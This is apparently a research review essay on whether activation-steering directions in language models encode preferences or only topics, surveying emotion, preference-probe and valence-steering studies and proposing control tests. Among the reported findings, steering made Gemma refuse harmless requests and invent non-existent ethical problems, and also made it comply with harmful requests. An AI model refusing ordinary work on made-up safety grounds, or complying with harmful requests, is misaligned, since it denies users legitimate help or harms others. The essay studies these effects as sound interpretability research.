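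A vector like this seems feasible, at least in other kinds of network. Spies, Edwards and colleagues argue in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that transformers rely on internal models of the mazes they solve, and such a model would naturally include walls.

Mini's group doesn't report a wall vector or any similar control. Besides testing the random vector, they replaced 11 randomly chosen channels with values from other mazes, to compare with the 11 channels that follow the cheese. Across 30 mazes, replacing the random channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by about the same amount whether the cheese in the other maze was in the same place (0.60 per cent) or not (0.54 per cent). Replacing the cheese channels changed them by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when it wasn't. This supports the claim that those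 channels carry the cheese's location, but the difference was smaller than Turner had expected.

The closest thing to a test of other concepts is Turner's remark, in the group's post, that he became less confident in the method for a time because "a few other 'X vectors'" had failed in the maze network. He doesn't say what they represented. If they represented things the mouse ignores, we would expect them to fail under any of the three readings.

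## Telling a preference from a topic in steered choices

Steering a language model can change which of two options it picks, even when the steering direction only makes a topic more prominent. In 2026, several groups described two options to a model, steered it, and asked which it preferred. This seems a more direct way to find out what a model values than watching where a mouse walks in a maze.

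### How a topic can decide a choice

Suppose a model has to say whether it would rather see a bridge or a museum. Steering with a bridge direction raises the score of the word "bridge", which makes that answer more likely whether or not the model prefers bridges. Golden Gate Claude's advice to spend $10 on the bridge toll could have arisen in much the same way.

Researchers can block this route by labelling the options A and B and asking only for the letter. Neither letter is related to bridges, so the direction no longer favours an answer by making its words more likely. But the later layers still process the subject. If the activations represent the bridge as the topic of the conversation, the model may well pick the option that continues the conversation, even if it has no preference for that option.

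One way around this is to ask the opposite question as well, namely which option the model would rather avoid. Call the model's bias towards naming the steered option b, and the change in its preference v. If the two simply add up, steering shifts the log-odds of naming that option by

b + v when the question is which to choose, and b − v when it is which to avoid.

So v is half the difference between the two shifts. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds by 1.2 on the first question and 0.8 on the second. Then b is 1.0 and v is only 0.2, but a researcher who asked only the first question would attribute the whole 1.2 to a preference.

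Where in the text the researcher steers also matters. Clamping a feature throughout a conversation could change almost anything about the model. Steering only at the tokens that describe one option mostly changes what that option seems to be like, as the cheese vector probably changed what the maze network detected. If making an option seem kind led the model to prefer it, even after allowing for b, that would be evidence that the model favours kindness. But the preference would be in whatever part of the network responds to the kindness direction, and the steering would have worked by giving that part false information.

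### Steering activities with emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) steered options in this way in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on unemotional dialogues.

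They then wrote 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping plan a terrorist attack. They asked which activity Claude would prefer for every pair in both orders, 4,032 questions in all, and compared the scores of the letters A and B. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. Openly admitting uncertainty ranked highest with 2,885 points, and giving instructions for a mass casualty attack ranked lowest with 521.

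Before any steering, how active the emotion directions were on an activity's words correlated with these ratings. Activities tended to rank higher when "blissful" was more active (r = 0.71) and lower when "hostile" was more active (r = −0.74). But "blissful" was fairly active on working on something genuinely boring, which ranked low, and hardly active on admitting uncertainty, which ranked first.

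In the steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues took 35 of the emotions and added each one's direction to the words of half the activities, leaving the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity that had been evenly matched would then win 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". These shifts are real but small next to the 2,364 points between the top and bottom of the list. The effect of steering with an emotion correlated strongly with how well that emotion had predicted the ratings beforehand (r = 0.85).

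Making blissful words more likely can't favour the answer "A", so the simplest confound doesn't apply. A general bias towards naming the steered option also wouldn't explain why "blissful" and "hostile" have opposite effects. The 35 directions came from the same method and had the same strength, so they serve as controls for one another, and their orderly pattern is hard to explain by disturbance alone. But the experiment compares steered activities with unsteered ones. Sofroniew and colleagues report no results there for a random direction or for an unrelated subject such as weddings, so we don't know how much an unemotional direction would have changed the ratings.

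The researchers checked whether the steered model still understood the options by asking it to describe an activity while they steered on the activity's words. Steering with "blissful" at strength 0.3 led Claude to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model about what the activity is. They used 0.5 in the preference experiment, so some of the change in ratings may have come from Claude misreading the options rather than from a change in its preferences.

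Sofroniew and colleagues tested two directions that predicted the ratings about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that circuitry in those layers may pick up the emotion on each option's words and use it to choose. How well an emotion predicted the ratings depended largely on how pleasant a language model judged it to be (r = 0.76). So steering with "blissful" probably raised ratings because bliss is pleasant, not because of anything specific to bliss.

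Steering can easily add pleasantness even when a model has nothing to choose between. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes steering three small models on 50 neutral prompts with a direction for good news. Adding the direction made the prompts more positive on average, and subtracting it shifted between 70 and 84 per cent of them towards the negative. Steering could easily make an option look pleasant in the same way. If the model then picks that option, the steering has changed how the option looks, but the model already preferred pleasant things.

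### Tired, hungry and sore

Sofroniew and colleagues find emotion concepts notable because of how the model uses them in playing the Assistant, the character that answers users. They say they don't mean to give these concepts "unique status" over others, including hunger and physical soreness, which hardly apply to a language model.

This suggests a test of the motivational reading. Claude has no body, so hunger and soreness are poor candidates for its motives. If adding the "hungry" or "sore" direction to an activity lowered its rating about as much as an equally unpleasant emotion did, the effect would seem to depend on how unpleasant the concept is in human writing. It would then give us no reason to think that Claude has that state. If the bodily directions had no effect, that would be some evidence that emotions are more closely connected to Claude's choices.

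The 171 words include "tired", "sleepy", "weary", "worn out" and "sluggish", but not "hungry" or "sore". The researchers' clustering puts those five in a group with "bored" and "depressed". "Hurt" is also on the list, but its group includes "heartbroken" and "humiliated", so it probably represents hurt feelings more than physical pain. The directions for a first version of the test therefore already exist, but Sofroniew and colleagues spell out rating shifts only for "blissful" and "hostile", so the question remains open. "Tired" would also be an imperfect choice, and a worse one than "hungry", because tiring tasks are often dull and a model could avoid dull tasks for reasons unrelated to sleep.

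Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' other findings fit the idea that these directions represent emotions as topics. The same directions are active for a user's emotions, a fictional character's and the Assistant's, and they are largely similar before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model works by playing a character, so whatever it uses to represent characters will affect how it behaves. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect the directions to affect behavior, but a direction that represents a bridge also affects behavior.

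### A vector fitted to choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) started from a model's choices and looked for a direction that predicts them. Their stated aim was to find an evaluative representation, which they define as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context (for example, that ice cream is good, not just that it is cold). They require it to predict what the model prefers, to change when the preference changes, and to alter the model's choices when they steer with it.

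They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let the model decide which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then looked for the utilities, one number μ per task, that made the observed choices most likely under the rule

P(i chosen over j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84 per cent of the time.

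Next they ran the model on each task by itself, recorded the activation x at the token that ends the request, and trained a linear probe to predict the utility:

μ̂ = w·x + b

In this formula, b is a constant and the list w is called the preference vector. The probe receives one task at a time, so it can't work by detecting which of two options the model is about to name.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left one of 14 topics out of the training and tested on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. So the probe had learned more than which topics, such as mathematics, are popular. It could still have relied on properties that tasks on different topics share, such as how harmful or how clearly defined they are. A probe trained on a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's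 content as a list of numbers, did worse than the Gemma and Qwen probes.

### Changing the preference but not the task

Gilg and colleagues then kept the task the same and changed the preference by putting "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before tasks about cheese. Both sentences mention cheese, so a representation of the subject should be about equally active after either. The probe's scores rose after the first and fell after the second, and these changes correlated closely with the changes in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). The correlation was still 0.88 when they told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and gave it mathematics problems about cheese.

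Another test used ten-sentence biographies that differed in a single sentence. In one version, the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in the other, finds them painfully dull. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A random ranking would put it first about one time in 50.

These tests are better than a comparison with weddings or bridges, because the subject is present on both sides and only the attitude to it changes. But they don't show whose attitude the vector represents. A reader can tell from the biography that this person would enjoy a TED talk, even if the reader wouldn't. A representation of "this would suit the character described above" could therefore pass all of these tests. Gilg and colleagues might accept that, since they define favourability relative to the model's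 current context, and a model that plays the character will act on what suits the character. But then the preference belongs to the role, and a single sentence of text can reverse it.

One test used a persona prompt that makes the model evil. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and gave each request a pre-written answer that complied. By default, Gemma's preference vector scored the harmless answers 4.52 points higher. With the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe scored the harmless answers higher in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 points respectively. A different persona, which claims to have feelings but isn't malicious, narrowed the gap without reversing it.

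The gap reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activation at the end of the answer. In Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. The text encoder's gap also shrank, so shrinkage alone is weaker evidence of an evaluation than a reversal is.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a vector trained on the default Assistant could predict the evil persona's choices. The two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.146, so a vector that represented only the Assistant's preferences would be expected to make predictions that correlated slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The actual correlation was +0.243, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. For every pair of the seven personas they studied, a vector trained on one persona predicted the other's utilities better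 than the correlation between their utilities would suggest. However, when they trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for it, vectors trained on either the Assistant or that character barely predicted the other's preferences.

### What the preference vector does to a choice

The researchers steered Gemma's choices at layer 23 by adding the vector to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. Raising the steering strength from −0.06 to +0.06 increased the chance that Gemma completed the steered task from 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. These strengths, like Anthropic's, are fractions of the typical size of an activation, so they were much smaller than the strength of 0.5 that made Claude lose track of the fraud.

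Gemma could still be misreading the tasks, avoiding them because subtracting the vector makes them look dangerous. Some evidence supports this. With the vector subtracted throughout, Gemma refused harmless requests and made up safety concerns to justify refusing. In one experiment, the researchers subtracted the vector on a routine detail in a long business scenario, and Gemma raised non-existent ethical problems 49 per cent of the time. When they subtracted it on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt instead, the rate was 2 per cent.

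The evil persona's choices are evidence against this explanation. If adding the vector made a task look safe, a persona that prefers harmful tasks should have avoided that task. Instead, it chose whichever task had the positive steering, including harmless ones. The vector therefore represents more than how harmful a task is, and this result is probably the best evidence in the study that it represents an evaluation.

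The vector may instead mark a task as the one to do, or as what the answer will be about, without representing any liking for it. Training the probe on single tasks doesn't exclude this, because the same marker may distinguish a task the model is ready to answer from one it is about to refuse. Gilg and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how salient a task is. In their steering experiment, the model always picks a task to complete, so the results combine the naming bias b and the preference v into one number. They could separate the two by asking Gemma which task it would rather drop. They could also ask it to pick one of two statements about Abraham Lincoln, with no task to do. If steering affected that choice just as strongly, the vector would look more like a general marker for selection.

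Adding the vector throughout an open-ended conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, as we'd expect from a "do this" signal. But Gemma also refused some work as beneath it, which such a signal wouldn't obviously produce.

"Preference" may also be too narrow a name for the vector. The probe scores true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as a sign that the vector generalises. But they also describe Lu, Song and Wang (2025), *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, as showing that a single axis in a smaller Qwen model controls choices about value, sentiment and truth. The preference vector might similarly represent general approval, which covers agreeing with a statement as well as liking a task.

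The two models also differ on steering, the most important point. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, but steering Qwen with the vector produced no comparable swing. So only Gemma's vector has met all three of the researchers' conditions. Qwen sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the researchers suspect that this interferes with adding a direction at one layer. If so, Qwen may still have an evaluative representation. But if we had seen only the strong predictions for Qwen, we might have assumed that steering would work too.

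### Making a meaningless place pleasant

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran the experiment that comes closest to using ordinary topics as a control in a choice. They computed a direction from passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. A model then wrote six short passages about each of two meaningless places, with names like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They steered the model while it wrote about one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

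Steering made the passages themselves happier or sadder, so the model could have chosen by rereading them. In a stricter version, the model wrote everything without steering. The researchers applied the direction only while the model reprocessed the finished passages about one zone, so the text was the same in every condition. The only difference was in the stored results of earlier processing (the KV cache), which a transformer consults when it writes later tokens. They measured the choice as

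m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and compared m with and without steering. In five of the seven models, m rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, by more at higher strengths. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect, although Gemma-3-27B is the model in which Gilg and colleagues got their swing from 1 to 99 per cent. The two groups used different directions and asked for different choices, so this isn't a contradiction, but it is a warning against generalising from either.

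Berg and Kaiser then built three ordinary directions by the same general procedure: indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. They checked that each one tended to push answers the intended way and injected it at the same size. In the five models, these directions shifted the choice less than pleasantness did. Some shifted it the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which looks more like an aversion to being steered than a preference for the outdoors. Three contrasts are few, and these directions did have some effect. Still, pleasantness passes this comparison, which the emotion study lacked.

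They also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown an effect on the first question, so a bias towards naming the steered zone can't explain it. When they averaged the first effect with the sign-flipped second effect, as in the calculation of v above, pleasantness had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, the whole effect came from the question about avoiding.

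So these models do favour the zone that the direction makes pleasant, but this doesn't show that the direction is itself the preference. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steered during her visits instead. In the three models they tested, this moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits did, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. In a related test, predictions about a third person who had been to neither zone shifted at least as much as the model's own preference. The direction seems to have marked the zone as a good choice for anyone deciding where to go. Berg and Kaiser likewise conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone.

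Results from earlier versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, support distinguishing a pleasantness direction from a preference for pleasant options. The version trained only to predict text already had almost the same pleasantness direction, but adding it barely affected that version's choices. The effect grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. The model seems to have learned to represent pleasantness from text prediction, and to act on it from later training. Another possible explanation for part of this is that a model without chat training may not treat the question as a choice it has to make, which would also explain why the words of the passages had little effect on its choices.

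Finally, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared the steering, without explaining what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering and 21 per cent at half strength, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under random directions. Calling a tool and naming a zone share little vocabulary, so this is some evidence that the same preference appears in a second kind of behaviour. But the steering was on when the model made the decision, and text that sounds distressed may naturally lead to a reset. A direction for errors or broken machines would be a good control, since it might also increase use of the tool without creating an unpleasant state. The model also showed little sign of seeking the positive state. It turned positive steering on in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent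 when it had experienced no steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

### From choosing to working

If a model values something, we might expect this to affect its work as well as its stated preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five leading models without steering. The models' preferences among entities were highly consistent across two ways of measuring them. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often to recommend donations to the entities they liked less.

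On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. On complex tasks that the models carried out as agents, the researchers found no evidence that preferences affected performance. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. The two results concern different measures, and a model could give up earlier on a task that benefits a cause it dislikes without doing worse on the tasks it finishes.

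In steering experiments, then, preferences are easiest to find in a model's advice and stated choices. But if a model steered towards a charity recommends it, steering that only makes the model more likely to mention the charity might have produced the same result. It would be stronger evidence of a preference if the model also worked harder for the charity. Finding no extra effort would be less informative, because models' ordinary preferences often don't show up in their work either.

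### Directions for twenty human values

Researchers can also examine how directions for different values relate to one another. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that arranges human values in a circle. Compatible values such as benevolence and universalism lie close together, and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity lie far apart. With 20 values spaced evenly, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

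cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers computed steering directions for all 20 values with seven methods and compared the similarities between directions with these predictions.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, methods based on differences between activations gave rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.51. Methods that train a direction to produce the desired answers gave correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, none of them statistically significant. Both groups steered towards the chosen value about equally well, but directions that fitted the circle tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, while the trained directions affected other values less predictably.

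This is a useful check on what a direction represents, and it shows something that the success rate alone would not. It is much weaker evidence about what the model values. People who praise conformity seldom praise self-direction at the same time, so a model can learn the circle from text without preferring any of the values on it. The model's ordinary activations already showed some of the pattern (0.22). The best correlation also fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions, although developers use that kind of training to give a model its values.

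The steering scores also don't separate preference from topic. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how often the model picked an answer in line with the value over a neutral one. Only the first answer was about the value, so a direction that just steered the model toward the topic could have scored well.

### Tests that a topic direction should fail

The table lists tests on which the two kinds of direction should give different results, with the experiment that comes closest to each.

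| Test | Direction that only brings up X | Direction that acts through a value component for X | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which option to avoid | Still names the steered option more often | Names it less often | Berg and Kaiser, for pleasantness: the effect reversed |
| Run ordinary concepts in the same choice | Shifts the choice about as much as they do | Shifts it more | Berg and Kaiser, with three contrasts: pleasantness shifted it more |
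| Keep the subject and change the attitude to it | Is equally active | Changes with the attitude | Gilg and colleagues, by prompting: the vector changed |
| Make both options equally about X | No shift | Shifts towards the outcome that is better for X | None of these studies |
| Offer a second route to the outcome | Ignores it | Takes it when it can | Berg and Kaiser, with a tool, in one model |
| Make mentioning X harmful to X | Goes on mentioning it | Mentions it less | None of these studies |
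| Put a price on the outcome | Pays no more than with other subjects | Pays more, up to a point | A tool experiment with a pain direction |

All the positive results come from tests of pleasantness or of preference in general. None of the studies applied these tests to a particular value such as honesty or kindness, though most claims about steering and values concern particular values. Pleasantness is also an unusual case, because representing something as pleasant is already close to representing it as worth choosing. Representing something as honest or kind is further from that, so a direction for either value could fail the tests that the pleasantness direction passed.

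The easiest of the missing tests would be to make both options equally about the subject. A researcher could steer a model with a kindness direction and have it choose between thanking a nurse for her kindness and mocking her for it. Kindness is the subject of both, so making the topic more prominent shouldn't by itself favour either. She would have to apply the direction to the whole prompt, or equally to both options, because steering only one could make the model treat mockery as kind. She should also test a direction for politeness or good cheer, since that would probably lead the model to thank the nurse too. If the kindness direction still favoured thanks more strongly, she could change the facts so that thanking the nurse would get her into trouble, and see whether the model withheld the thanks.

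Berg and Kaiser describe work similar to the price test, in which a steered model can press a button to remove a pain-related direction, but doing so lowers its performance on a task. Steering along the pain direction changed how models used such tools. To turn this into a test of a value, a researcher would raise the performance penalty step by step and record the point at which the model stops pressing the button, first with the kindness direction and then with dozens of ordinary ones.
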